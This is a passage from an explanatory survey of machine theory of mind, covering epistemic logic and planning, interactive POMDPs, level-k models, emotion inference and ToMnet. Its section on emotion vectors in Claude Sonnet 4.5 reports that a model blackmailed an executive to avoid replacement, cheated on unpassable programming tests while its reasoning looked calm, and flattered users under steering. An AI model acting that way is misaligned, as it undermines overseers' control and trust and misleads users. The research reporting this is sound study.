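The repaired method also handles a second-order story. John puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. He then peeks through the window without Mary noticing and sees her move the chocolate to a box. The question is where Mary thinks John thinks the chocolate is. The final model has three worlds. In the actual world, the chocolate is in the box and John can see Mary. Mary's link leads from there to a second world, where the chocolate is in the box but John cannot see her. John's link leads from the second world to a third, where the chocolate is in the drawer, so the answer is the drawer. The same model also represents John's third-order belief that Mary mistakenly thinks he believes the chocolate is in the drawer.

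In *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Dissing and Bolander (2020) gave a humanoid robot this kind of reasoning, so that it could take other agents' perspectives. The logic works less well when people change their minds. If Sally wrongly believes the marble is elsewhere and someone truthfully tells her it is in the box, a standard announcement removes the only world she considered possible. With no worlds left, the definition implies that she believes everything, including contradictions. Bolander proposes handling such cases by also ranking worlds by plausibility. The agents in these models also reason better than people, since they believe every logical consequence of their beliefs. *Towards a Logical Formalisation of Theory of Mind* questions whether such an idealised logic can describe how real agents think about each other.

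### Planning what others will believe

A machine can also use the logic to plan. An epistemic planning problem consists of a starting model, a list of available actions and a goal, which may be someone's mental state. For example, Anne might want Sally not to know where the marble is, and the planner could find that Anne should ask Sally to go outside and then move the marble.

Bolander and Andersen (2011), in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, proved that this problem is undecidable when there are several agents, meaning that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a plan exists. A program that tries longer and longer sequences of actions will find a plan if there is one, but may search forever if there isn't.

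The proof uses Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine for any given Turing machine whether it will ever stop. Bolander and Andersen represent each used cell of the tape as a possible world. The links between worlds alternate between two agents, which keeps the cells in order, much as the links in the number puzzle form a chain. Each step of the machine becomes an action that changes the symbol in one world and, where necessary, adds a new world at the end. The goal is a model in which some world contains the machine's halting state. A plan exists exactly when the machine stops, so a method that solved every planning problem would also solve the halting problem.

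The result depends on unlimited nesting, since actions can keep lengthening the chain of "Anne thinks that Bob thinks". Bolander and Andersen show that the problem is decidable with one agent. They also note that a practical planner would stop searching after a reasonable time anyway.

Bolander, Burigana and Montali instead limit their planner to beliefs nested no deeper than a chosen depth *b*. After each action, the planner replaces its model with the smallest one that agrees on all statements up to that depth. A long chain of worlds that all contain the same facts can shrink to a single world. Actions whose effects depend on beliefs reduce the depth to which the model is accurate. For example, if a model is accurate to three levels and the next action's effects depend on what Bob knows, the planner can rely on only two levels afterwards.

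The limit guarantees that the search ends, but it can take a very long time. The problem is complete for the class (b + 1)-EXPTIME, which means that each extra level adds another exponential to the worst case. At depth 1, the time can grow roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where *n* is the size of the problem. At depth 2, it can grow roughly like 2 raised to that whole quantity. The time grows much more slowly if the numbers of agents and basic facts stay small.

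### Interactive POMDPs

Epistemic logic can represent that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, but not that she is 70 per cent sure. It also doesn't describe how she will act on that belief. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, includes probabilities and rewards, but ordinarily treats other people as part of the environment. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) extends the POMDP by including the other agent's mind in the state of the world.

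Call the two agents Ines (*i*) and Jack (*j*). Ines's interactive state space is

ISᵢ = S × Mⱼ

where S is the set of physical states and Mⱼ is the set of possible models of Jack. A model can be as simple as "Jack acts at random". An intentional model includes his beliefs, what he can do and observe, and what he wants, and assumes that he acts rationally. Jack's beliefs may in turn be about Ines. She assigns a probability to every combination of physical state and model, and updates these probabilities after each turn:

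b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ b(s, m) × P(aⱼ | m) × T(s′ | s, a) × Oᵢ(oᵢ | s′, a) × Oⱼ(oⱼ | s′, a) × τ(m, aⱼ, oⱼ, m′)

The sum runs over every earlier state *s* and model *m*, and over everything Jack might have done (aⱼ) and observed (oⱼ). For each possibility, Ines multiplies her earlier probability b(s, m) by the probability that Jack would act that way. T is the probability that their joint action *a* leads to the new state s′. Oᵢ is the probability of what Ines then observes, and Oⱼ is the probability of what Jack observes. The last term, τ, is 1 if Jack's action and observation would turn model *m* into m′, and 0 otherwise. So to update her own beliefs, Ines has to work out how Jack updates his.

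Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a game in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. On each turn, a player can open a door or listen. A player gains 10 points for finding the prize, loses 100 for meeting the tiger, and loses 1 for listening. A listener hears the tiger's growl from the correct side 85 per cent of the time. After anyone opens a door, the game places the tiger at random again. The doors creak, so each player can also hear, with 90 per cent accuracy, whether the other has opened one.

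Suppose Ines has no idea where the tiger is and knows that Jack has none either. She listens, and predicts that Jack will listen too, since opening a door would be reckless. She does not hear what he hears, but she knows that it will leave him either 85 per cent or 15 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left. Then she hears a growl from the left and no creak. Her probabilities change like this:

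| Tiger | Jack's probability for "left" | Before she hears the growl | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

She is now 85 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left, but only 74.5 per cent sure that Jack thinks so too, because he may have misheard. If one turn remains, she can also predict that Jack will listen again, because opening a door is worthwhile only for someone at least 90 per cent sure of the tiger's position.

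Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared this agent with an ordinary POMDP agent that assumed Jack would open each door 10 per cent of the time, whatever had happened. In a game with one turn, modelling Jack did not help. With two turns, Ines gained from knowing that he would play differently as the end approached. With three, she also gained from tracking his beliefs. By the second turn she expected him to listen with probability 0.966, even though she had started with no information about his beliefs. Her predictions matter because if Jack opens a door, everything she has heard about the tiger becomes useless.

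### Why the nesting has to stop

Ines's model of Jack may include his model of her, which may include her model of him. If this nesting has no limit, she can only approximate the calculation, because it never ends. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi connect this to the halting problem, because a perfectly rational agent would have to model another agent's model of itself.

They therefore build the beliefs from the bottom up. At level 0, an agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents as noise. At level 1, it also has beliefs about level-0 agents, and so on up to a chosen level *l*. If the agent considers at most M models at each level, it has to solve on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about ten POMDPs at level 1 and a thousand at level 3, and even one can be very hard to solve.

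*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) lists three reasons why this takes so much computation. Ines has to consider every combination of physical state and belief that Jack might have, and there may be infinitely many. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of turns. Nesting makes both problems worse, since each level repeats them. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) makes beliefs easier to represent by replacing the full set of possibilities with a random sample. Each sampled model of Jack contains its own sample of what he might believe. The method does not reduce the number of possible plans.

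Deeper models also require more assumptions. The belief update requires the probability of each of Jack's actions, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi obtain by assuming that he always chooses an optimal action. Inverse planning already depends on such an assumption about how one person plans. A deeper model also depends on what Jack assumes about how Ines plans, so a mistake at the lowest level can affect every level above it.

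Stopping the nesting also has a drawback, because a level-1 agent's hypotheses do not include a correct model of a level-2 opponent, and more observation cannot add one.

### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models

Economists study the same problem with much simpler models. In a well-known game, each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Someone who doesn't think about the other players might choose any number, so such guesses average 50. A player who expects this should guess two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A player who expects everyone else to guess 33.3 should guess 22.2, and the next step gives 14.8. In a level-k model, a level-0 player chooses without thinking about others, and a level-k player gives the best reply to players at level k - 1. Here that means guessing

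50 × (2/3)ᵏ

which approaches 0 as *k* grows. Zero is also the game's Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice.

The level-k model makes the odd assumption that each player thinks everyone else reasons exactly one step less. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong replaced it in 2004 with their cognitive hierarchy model, in which a player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players who reason *k* steps follows a Poisson distribution,

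f(k) = e^(-τ) × τᵏ / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. Each player knows the relative shares of the levels below but overlooks players at the same level or above. Camerer, Ho and Chong found that an average of about 1.5 steps fits behaviour in many games. With τ at 1.5, the two models give these guesses:

| Steps | Share of players | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
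| 0 | 22% | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

If everyone guesses as in the last column, the average is 33.5 and the winning number is 22.3. The first step of reasoning brings a player 16.7 points closer to the winning number, the second another 6.7, the third 2.8 and the fourth 1.1. A player who reasons all the way to 0 misses by 22.3 points, twice as much as someone who stopped after one step. Reasoning further helps only if the player has a realistic idea of how far the others have reasoned.

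These models are good for estimating how deeply people reason, based on their choices, and for predicting how a crowd will behave. They do not represent what a particular person has seen, so they could not solve the Sally-Anne task without a separate account of Sally's beliefs.

### How deep is deep enough?

People do not seem to reason through many levels of nested beliefs. Premack and Woodruff's limit of about four levels describes what people can follow with effort, and they use fewer in competitive games. In an interview for AIhub, *AI and Theory of Mind* (2026), the computer scientist Nitay Alon puts the usual depth at "I think you think" or perhaps one step more. In simulations of competitive games by Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij, first-order and second-order theory of mind gave agents a clear advantage, while higher orders added little.

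Alon argues that representing deeply nested beliefs is valuable because of deception, since people can communicate and coordinate with much less nesting. He got the idea from his son, who was about four. Alon asked the boy whether he would like to watch television or hear a bedtime story. The boy guessed that his father wanted to know which one to threaten to take away later, so he said the opposite of the truth, that he disliked television and loved stories. To do this, the boy had to think about what his father would believe he wanted.

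In Alon's first model, an agent pretends to prefer oranges to apples to get a discount. An agent that knows about this trick learns to distrust the choices it sees, which gives the deceiver an incentive to reason one step further. But in Alon's next model, an agent that reasons too deeply assumes everyone is equally cunning and behaves as if it were paranoid, suspecting a bluff even when an honest customer buys oranges because she likes them. Alon counts this harm, along with the mental effort, as a possible reason why people developed only a step or two of such reasoning. His evidence comes from simulated agents, so it shows that the explanation could work, but not that human reasoning developed this way.

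An agent may not know how deeply another agent reasons. Alon proposes that it stop modelling the other agent when its models keep failing. If a deceiver reasons more deeply than the agent does, none of the agent's hypotheses will fit the deceiver's behaviour, but the agent can notice that its predictions are wrong more often than they should be. It then switches to a simple rule that does not depend on what the other agent thinks. This protects it without requiring it to model another level of nested beliefs.

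The remedy should work best against a deceiver whose behaviour looks strange from the start. A deceiver who acts as the victim expects until the stakes are high would give no warning, and an honest person with unusual tastes might set off a false alarm. Alon plans to study how people learn from social cues when to think hard about someone else's mind and when they needn't, such as when buying coffee. He thinks language models should also have some theory of mind, but not too much.

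## How can a machine work out what someone feels?

A machine can work out what someone feels by reading signals, such as a face, a tone of voice or the wording of a message, or by reasoning from the person's situation, goals and expectations. Suppose a woman opens a letter and her face hardly moves. A camera would pick up very little, but a friend who knows she has applied to the same college three times and glimpses the word "unfortunately" can make a good guess. Reasoning of this kind builds on the techniques for inferring goals and beliefs. It sometimes has to represent nested beliefs too, since embarrassment, for example, depends on what a person thinks others think of her.

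### Reading faces

Technology companies have invested heavily in reading signals of emotion. Microsoft, for example, offered software that it said could detect anger, contempt, fear and other emotions in video of a face. It assumed that people in every culture communicate these emotions with particular expressions. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) examined that assumption by reviewing more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's announcement *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*.

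A facial movement reveals an emotion only if it is both reliable and specific. A scowl is a reliable sign of anger if angry people usually scowl, and a specific one if other people rarely do. The evidence for reliability is weak. In a meta-analysis of 47 studies that Barrett and colleagues cite, people made the expected face in an average of only 19 per cent of emotional episodes. There is even less evidence for specificity, because most studies do not report how often people make a face without feeling the emotion. The Duchenne smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes, is supposedly a sign of authentic happiness, but people can produce it when they are not happy. Only 8 of 55 winning judo fighters smiled this way in one study, and 25 of 119 in another. Interaction with the audience predicted the smile better than a fighter's own report of his happiness.

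Bayes' rule shows why it is hard for a machine to infer anger from a scowl alone. Suppose angry people scowl 20 per cent of the time and other people scowl 5 per cent of the time, perhaps from concentration or bright sunlight. If a stranger has a 5 per cent chance of being angry, seeing her scowl raises that chance only to 17 per cent. If the observer also knows that a colleague has just taken credit for her work, the chance might be 60 per cent before the observer sees her face. A scowl would then raise it to 86 per cent, and no scowl would lower it only to 56 per cent. In this example, knowing the situation changes the estimate more than seeing the face does.

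Other researchers hold that six basic emotions have universal facial signals. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes the best-known evidence, in which members of a preliterate group in Papua New Guinea showed what their faces would look like in situations such as the death of a child. Americans reportedly recognised these expressions with high accuracy. Barrett and colleagues give less impressive figures for a study of this kind. American students chose from six emotion words, so guessing would be right about 17 per cent of the time. They picked the intended word 73 per cent of the time for happiness and 68 per cent for sadness, but only 27 per cent for surprise and 18 per cent for fear.

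Asking people to match posed faces to emotion words may also exaggerate how much they agree. This method produces apparent support for universal expressions even when researchers have invented both the emotion and its expression. Posed faces also resemble the stereotypes more closely than spontaneous ones do, and Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured spontaneous expressions during emotional events in remote societies. The evidence that people share some ideas about what emotions look like is therefore stronger than the evidence that emotions have consistent expressions a camera could detect.

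Faces still carry some information about emotion. For every emotion tested except fear, people made the expected face more often than chance would predict. A common reply to the critics is that a machine should combine the face with its context, and Barrett and colleagues think that facial movements might become diagnostic if researchers measured them together with the situation, the culture and the person's history. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, researchers showed people photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. People judged the emotions differently when they could also read the scenario, but because the actors were only portraying emotions, this doesn't show that context made the judgements more accurate. Bayes' rule gives a reason to expect that it would, as long as the observer understands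 the situation correctly.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that better algorithms would not solve the problem of inferring emotion from the face alone. They wrote that existing products detect facial movements and that it was premature to use them to decide what people feel. This concern is also relevant to legal limits on emotion recognition.

### From events to emotions

Appraisal theory traces emotions to a person's evaluation of events, which explains why the situation matters so much. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) lists typical questions in such an evaluation: did the person get what they wanted, who caused the event, could the person influence it, and how likely was it? The paper cites a study in which a classifier received people's ratings of 25 appraisals for each of 6,000 real events. From 14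 emotions, the classifier picked the one the person had reported for 51 per cent of the events.

The theory can also explain facial expressions. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which individual appraisals produce parts of an expression, and observers infer the appraisals before they name an emotion. For example, widened eyes might show that an event was unexpected, and a smile might show that it was welcome, but neither would reveal a complete emotion.

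In 1988 Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins published a set of appraisal rules now known as the OCC model. It classifies emotions as reactions to events, to people's actions or to objects. A person feels disappointment when something she hoped for doesn't happen, and relief when something she feared doesn't happen. Anger combines distress at an event with disapproval of whoever caused it. A program can apply these rules directly, but someone has to tell it what the person hoped for or feared.

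In 2015, Desmond Ong, Jamil Zaki and Noah Goodman replaced such rules with quantities. According to Houlihan and colleagues, Ong's team studied how observers expect lottery players to feel, and could predict the observers' ratings of eight emotions from three numbers: the amount won, the prediction error (the amount won minus the amount expected) and the absolute value of that error.

Suppose two players each spin a wheel with three equal sectors, and both win $30:

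| Amounts on the wheel | Expected | Won | Prediction error | Likely emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30, $60, $90 | $60 | $30 | -$30 | Disappointment |
| $0, $0, $30 | $10 | $30 | +$20 | Relief |

The first player did worse than she expected, and the second avoided the more likely result of winning nothing. The size of the error measures surprise, which is slightly greater for the first player. But if the first player had needed exactly $30 for a train home, she might feel relieved too. The lottery model cannot represent this, because it predicts the same emotions for everyone who gets the same result.

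### Split or steal

Houlihan and colleagues accounted for differences between players by inferring what each one wanted. They used a British game show in which two players, here called Arthur and Bella, compete for a pot of, say, $100,000. The players first promise each other, in front of an audience, that they will split the pot. Each then secretly chooses to split or steal. If both split, each takes half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

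The model first uses inverse planning to infer Arthur's motives from his choice. It assumes that he values a choice *a* at

U(a) = Σ P(b) × [w₁ × v(M - m) - w₂ × v(A) - w₃ × v(D)]

The sum runs over Bella's two possible choices *b*, and P(b) is the probability that Arthur assigns to each. M is the money he would win, and *m* is what he expected to win before he saw the pot. A is how much more he would get than Bella, and D is how much less. The function *v* makes each extra dollar count for less than the one before. The three weights represent how much he cares about money, about not taking more than his share, and about not getting less. He then chooses by a softmax rule.

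Because the game is public, the full model adds three weights for reputation, which represent how much Arthur cares what the audience will conclude about his other motives. To choose, he has to imagine the audience applying inverse planning to him.

Arthur's choice is also evidence of what he expected Bella to do. Suppose half of all players are trusting and give their opponent a 90 per cent chance of splitting, while the other half are distrustful and give 10 per cent. Suppose also that trusting players split 80 per cent of the time, and distrustful ones 20 per cent. If Arthur splits, he is probably trusting, and an observer should estimate that he gave Bella a 74 per cent chance of splitting. If he steals, the estimate is 26 per cent. So if Bella steals, Arthur will be much more surprised if he split than if he stole.

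In the second stage, the model calculates Arthur's appraisals by comparing the outcome with what he wanted, what he expected, and what would have happened if he or Bella had chosen differently. The third stage converts these appraisals into ratings of 20 emotions, using weights that Houlihan and colleagues fitted to the judgements of 554 people.

Houlihan and colleagues tested the model on the judgements of another 1,512 people, who saw a photograph and a short description of each player. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the model scored 0.85. Like the observers, it predicted more envy when a player split and his opponent stole, more guilt when he stole from someone who split, and more regret when both stole. Its score fell to 0.76 when they stopped it from inferring motives and expectations from the player's choice, and to 0.66 when they let it consider only money. Money alone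 could not explain joy, for instance, because observers expected a player who split and took half the pot to be about as joyful as one who stole and took it all.

The model could also adjust some of its predictions to the individual. Observers thought that a software engineer would care more than a city councillor about being taken advantage of, and would feel more envy if his opponent betrayed him. But they had only a photograph and a job description, so these differences came from stereotypes, and the model reproduced them. Houlihan and colleagues were modelling how people predict emotions, and did not measure what any player felt. They note that people make systematic errors in these predictions, so a machine that copied the predictions perfectly would make the same errors.

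### Emotional-intelligence tests

A researcher had to write the game's rules and possible motives into that model. Language models can take an ordinary description instead. With text, the distinction between signals and situations is less clear. If a user writes that her dog died this morning, a reader can infer an emotion from the event even though she hasn't named one.

Tests of emotional intelligence use similar descriptions and ask, for example, what the person in a story probably feels or what would help her. Katja Schlegel and colleagues reported in 2025 that several language models chose the answer scored as correct more often than people did. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) also notes that language models have occasionally surpassed people on tasks that involve recognising and reasoning about emotions.

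A high test score shows that a model agrees with the answer key. The person in the story is usually fictional, so the key records a judgement of how she would feel, and real people in that position may feel differently. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) cites research in which language models were more accurate about the appraisals people attribute to others than about those people report for themselves. Their accuracy also varied with the kind of appraisal. A test item also supplies the relevant facts and a short list of answers, whereas someone in a real conversation may leave out the most important fact.

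The score also doesn't show how a model reached its answer. The model might have worked out what the event meant to the person, or just associated certain words with certain emotions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* looked for evidence in the activations. The study used trained probes to locate information about emotions and appraisals, then altered the activations that represented particular appraisals. Strengthening the representation of a person's own responsibility for an event changed the inferred emotion from sadness to guilt, as appraisal theory predicts. This suggests that the models' inferences depend at least partly on something like an appraisal.

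### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, made a more detailed study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was one of the leading models when they examined it. They work for Anthropic, the company that developed it. They started with 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, about a character who feels that emotion. The stories could not contain the word itself or a direct synonym. Sofroniew and colleagues then ran the stories back through the model, recorded its activations, and calculated a vector for each emotion *e*:

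v(e) = average activations in stories about *e* - average activations across all the emotions

The researchers also removed patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral dialogues. The result for each emotion is a vector, a list of numbers that represents a direction in the space of possible activations. The closer the activations for a new text lie to that direction, the more strongly the model is representing the emotion. Because the model wrote the stories, the vectors capture its own concept of each emotion, which may not match what people feel.

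The vectors respond to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user says she feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. When Sofroniew and colleagues raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active. The user expresses no fear, so the vector reflects the danger she is in and would be a misleading guide to her emotions.

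Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the model distinguishes the user's emotion from that of its own persona, the helpful assistant it has learned to play. They wrote eight messages that call for a reply in a different emotional tone from their own. In one, a man says that his boss has fired him without warning after fifteen years. They compared the activations at the end of each message with those just before the reply. The emotions represented at the two points were almost unrelated (correlation 0.11), and the "loving" vector became more active before every reply. The activations just before a reply also predicted its emotional content well (correlation 0.87).

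A further experiment used dialogues in which the two speakers had different emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other person's. The same two sets applied whether the user or the assistant was speaking, and to characters called Person 1 and Person 2. The model therefore represents the user's emotion separately from its persona's, but it distinguishes them by who is speaking, and the researchers found no vectors reserved for the persona. They also found no convincing sign of a lasting mood. The vectors track the emotion relevant to the words being processed, although the model can look back at earlier parts of the conversation when needed.

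Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by adding them to the model's activations or subtracting them, a technique called steering. In one scenario, the model plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final one recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. The earlier version blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of trials. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this to 72 per cent, while subtracting it or adding the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. Adding either "happy" or "sad" also made blackmail less common, so the effect did not depend simply on whether the mood was good or bad.

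The results were similar for seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when the researchers strongly suppressed the "desperate" vector, and about 70 per cent when they strongly amplified it. The text did not always show the change, and in one case the model's written reasoning stayed calm and methodical while it cheated.

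Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector also made the model more likely to agree with users when it should not, while subtracting these vectors made it harsher. For example, when a user believed that her paintings predicted disasters, the model normally suggested politely that she was noticing coincidences, but with the "loving" vector added, it told her that her art was a gift.

These experiments show that the vectors can change the model's behaviour, although steering imposes activations that may be rare in ordinary use. Sofroniew and colleagues think the model acquired the vectors mostly by learning to predict human writing, because knowing how a character feels makes it easier to predict what the character will do next. The model uses the same representations when it plays the assistant. The researchers call the resulting patterns of behaviour "functional emotions".

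Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) states that functional emotions do not imply subjective experience and that its results do not settle whether language models feel anything. It also notes that the model differs from humans in having no heart rate or hormones, and in using the same vectors to represent the emotions of the user, fictional characters and its own persona. A person who receives terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas the model's vectors may shift with the sentence.

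## Can a neural network learn to model other agents by watching them?

A neural network can learn to predict simple agents by watching them, even when the agents act on false beliefs, but its predictions often fail in situations unlike those it was trained on. A network can learn the agents' habits and mistakes from examples, so it doesn't need the hand-written goals and planner that inverse planning requires. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built the best-known such system, ToMnet, and described it in *Machine Theory of Mind*.

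### How ToMnet works

ToMnet observes agents moving around a grid of 11 by 11 cells that contains walls and coloured objects. It receives the whole grid and every move, but no information about what an agent wants, how far it can see or how it chooses. It has three parts, all of them neural networks:

- The character network reads the agent's past episodes, turns each into a list of numbers and adds the lists up. The result is a character embedding, e_char.
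- The mental-state network reads the current episode so far, together with e_char, and produces a second embedding, e_mental.
- The prediction network takes both embeddings and the present state *s* of the grid, and gives a probability π̂(a | s, e_char, e_mental) for each possible next move *a*. It also predicts which object the agent will take and which cells it will visit.

The researchers trained the three networks together on a long series of agents. After each prediction, they adjusted the networks to reduce a loss. For next-move predictions, this loss is -log π̂, where π̂ is the probability the system assigned to the move the agent actually made. They call this meta-learning because the system learns how to learn about a new agent.

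Rabinowitz and colleagues interpret ToMnet in Bayesian terms. The network's weights, which stay fixed after training, act as a prior by encoding what the training agents had in common, while its embedding of a particular agent acts as a posterior by encoding what is distinctive about that agent. ToMnet can update its predictions quickly because it doesn't explicitly apply Bayes' rule or solve a planning problem for each possible goal.

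### From random agents to goal-seekers

The first experiment used agents simple enough for an exact calculation. Each chose among five moves (up, down, left, right or stay) with fixed probabilities and ignored its surroundings. The researchers drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, in which a parameter α controls how varied an agent's moves tend to be. If an observer has seen N moves and *n* of them were to the left, the probability that the next one is to the left is

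(n + α) / (N + 5α)

With α at 0.01, seeing an agent move left once raises the probability that its next move is also left from 20 to 96 per cent, because almost every agent in that population keeps repeating one move. With α at 3, the probability rises only to 25 per cent. ToMnet learned to approximate the exact probabilities for the population it trained on, and its predictions were worse for agents from a different population.

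The next agents pursued goals in grids that each contained four objects. Each agent strongly preferred one object, received a small penalty for every step and planned perfectly. After watching an agent for a single episode, ToMnet could predict which object that agent would go for in a new grid. Even with no past episodes, it predicted that an agent would move away from a corner or take the only object within reach. The researchers never gave ToMnet the agents' preferences, but its embeddings still grouped the agents by favourite object.

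In a variation, a fifth of the agents received a penalty fifty times as large for each step, so they usually took whichever object was nearest. If an agent had made a long detour to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the orange object from anywhere in a new grid. If it had taken a green object close by, ToMnet predicted that it would again take something nearby. ToMnet had learned that going far for an object is better evidence of a preference than taking one nearby.

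The researchers then used agents that were themselves neural networks, trained by reinforcement learning. These agents had to reach a cell marked with a star before going to their favourite object. Some were blind but had a memory, some could see a window of 5 by 5 cells but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents and then predicted the moves of 120 new ones. Converting its average loss into a typical probability for the move that the agent made gives these figures:

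| Networks used | Probability given to the actual move |
|---|---|
| Prediction network only | 33% |
| Prediction and mental-state networks | 38% |
| Prediction and character networks | 42% |
| All three | 48% |
| All three, with another agent's embeddings | 13% |

Guessing would give 20 per cent, so ToMnet did worse than chance when given the wrong agent's embeddings. When the researchers limited how much information the embeddings could hold, ToMnet also separated the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about. One group explored by following walls on the left and the other followed walls on the right.

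### A false-belief test in a grid

To create false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues sometimes swapped the four objects around just as an agent reached the star. If the agent couldn't see the swap, it headed for where its favourite had been, as Sally looks for her marble where she left it.

In the grid version of the Sally-Anne test, an agent sees the blue object it wants, walks away from it to reach the star, then decides where to go. The researchers varied the length of the walk, which determined whether the agent could see the objects being swapped. Agents that could see only a 5 by 5 window became much less likely to turn back if the swap happened within two cells of them, and did not change course if it happened further away. ToMnet, which saw every swap, predicted this pattern, but it did not learn a sharp limit to the agents' vision and overestimated the effect of distant swaps. When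 trained on agents with different fields of view, it inferred from their past behaviour how far each could see.

The pattern was similar even when ToMnet had seen no swaps in training. Rabinowitz and colleagues attribute this to ToMnet having watched competent agents with limited vision, not to anything special in its design.

These tests measured only ToMnet's predictions of behaviour. In the last experiment, the researchers trained the agents to report where they believed each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict the reports. It learned that agents with a narrower view were more likely to report false beliefs. But training this way requires a record of agents' beliefs, which is much harder to obtain for people. The reports also had no influence on the agents' moves, so predicting the reports correctly does not show that ToMnet had learned how beliefs cause behaviour.

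### The shortcut objection

In *Mind the Gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) argue that such networks may succeed through shortcuts, simple rules that produce the right answers without the intended reasoning. In ToMnet's false-belief test, whether the agent notices the swap depends largely on how far away it is. A network could therefore learn that agents react only to nearby changes, without representing what they believe. This would also explain why ToMnet did not need to see any swaps in training. Aru and colleagues do not claim that ToMnet used this shortcut, only that its score cannot rule one out.

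In an experiment modelled on research with chimpanzees, a subordinate agent learned to take food only when a dominant agent could not see it. Aru and colleagues point out that this resembles taking the other's perspective, but the agent could have succeeded using only the positions of the two agents and the food, and the directions the agents faced. Harder tasks do not necessarily prevent such shortcuts, because training rewards a network only for its score. Aru and colleagues recommend finding the part of the network that seems to represent another agent's mind, then removing it to see whether the network can still do the task. They also note that people use shortcuts to understand each other, especially when they are busy, so using one does not make a machine unlike a human.

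A shortcut should fail when the situation changes. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) tests this with tasks based on experiments with infants. A system watches eight short episodes in which a shape moves around a grid, followed by an expected or an unexpected ending. A network passes if its prediction error is larger for the unexpected ending. This error serves as a measure of surprise, which infants show by looking longer.

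Gandhi and colleagues trained three networks with designs inspired by ToMnet on thousands of simpler episodes. Separate episodes showed, for example, that agents walk around walls and that they have favourite objects. The test required the networks to combine what they had learned, and they mostly failed. In about 70 per cent of preference trials, two of them predicted that the agent would go to the closer object, whatever it had chosen before. The third mistook the agent's preference for an object for a preference for a place. One possible reason is that the objects in the training episodes on preferences were right beside the agent, so the networks had seen only short walks. These networks generalised badly, but other designs or training might do better.

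*AGENT* (2021), a benchmark by Tianmin Shu and colleagues, provides direct evidence that a network can score well by using a shortcut. A version of ToMnet scored 90 per cent on the kinds of scene it had trained on, about the same as a single human observer. In some of these scenes, the agent always moved away from an object behind a difficult obstacle, and the network used this cue instead of working out what the agent wanted. When the researchers left one type of trial out of training and tested the network on it, its score fell to 65 per cent. A system based on inverse planning scored 94 per cent in the same test, though it had the advantage of a built-in model of physics.

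### Adding structure

Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, took the hand-built approach to Gandhi and colleagues' tasks. Their model treats each agent as a softmax planner with its own preferences and its own rationality parameter β, and updates its estimates of both from one episode to the next. A new agent gets fresh estimates. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each system found the right ending more surprising, where guessing would score 50:

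| What the system has to expect | Three neural networks | Hand-built model |
|---|---|---|
| An agent keeps its favourite object | 26.3–48.3 | 99.7 |
| A new agent may have a different favourite | 48.2–50.3 | 99.2 |
| An agent may take another object if its favourite is walled off | 74.0–81.6 | 99.7 |
| An agent fetches a key only if a barrier is in the way | 67.0–79.9 | 98.5 |
| A rational agent takes an efficient path | 82.5–88.8 | 96.0 |

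The hand-built model started with the assumptions about agents that the benchmark tests, as well as the rules of the grid.

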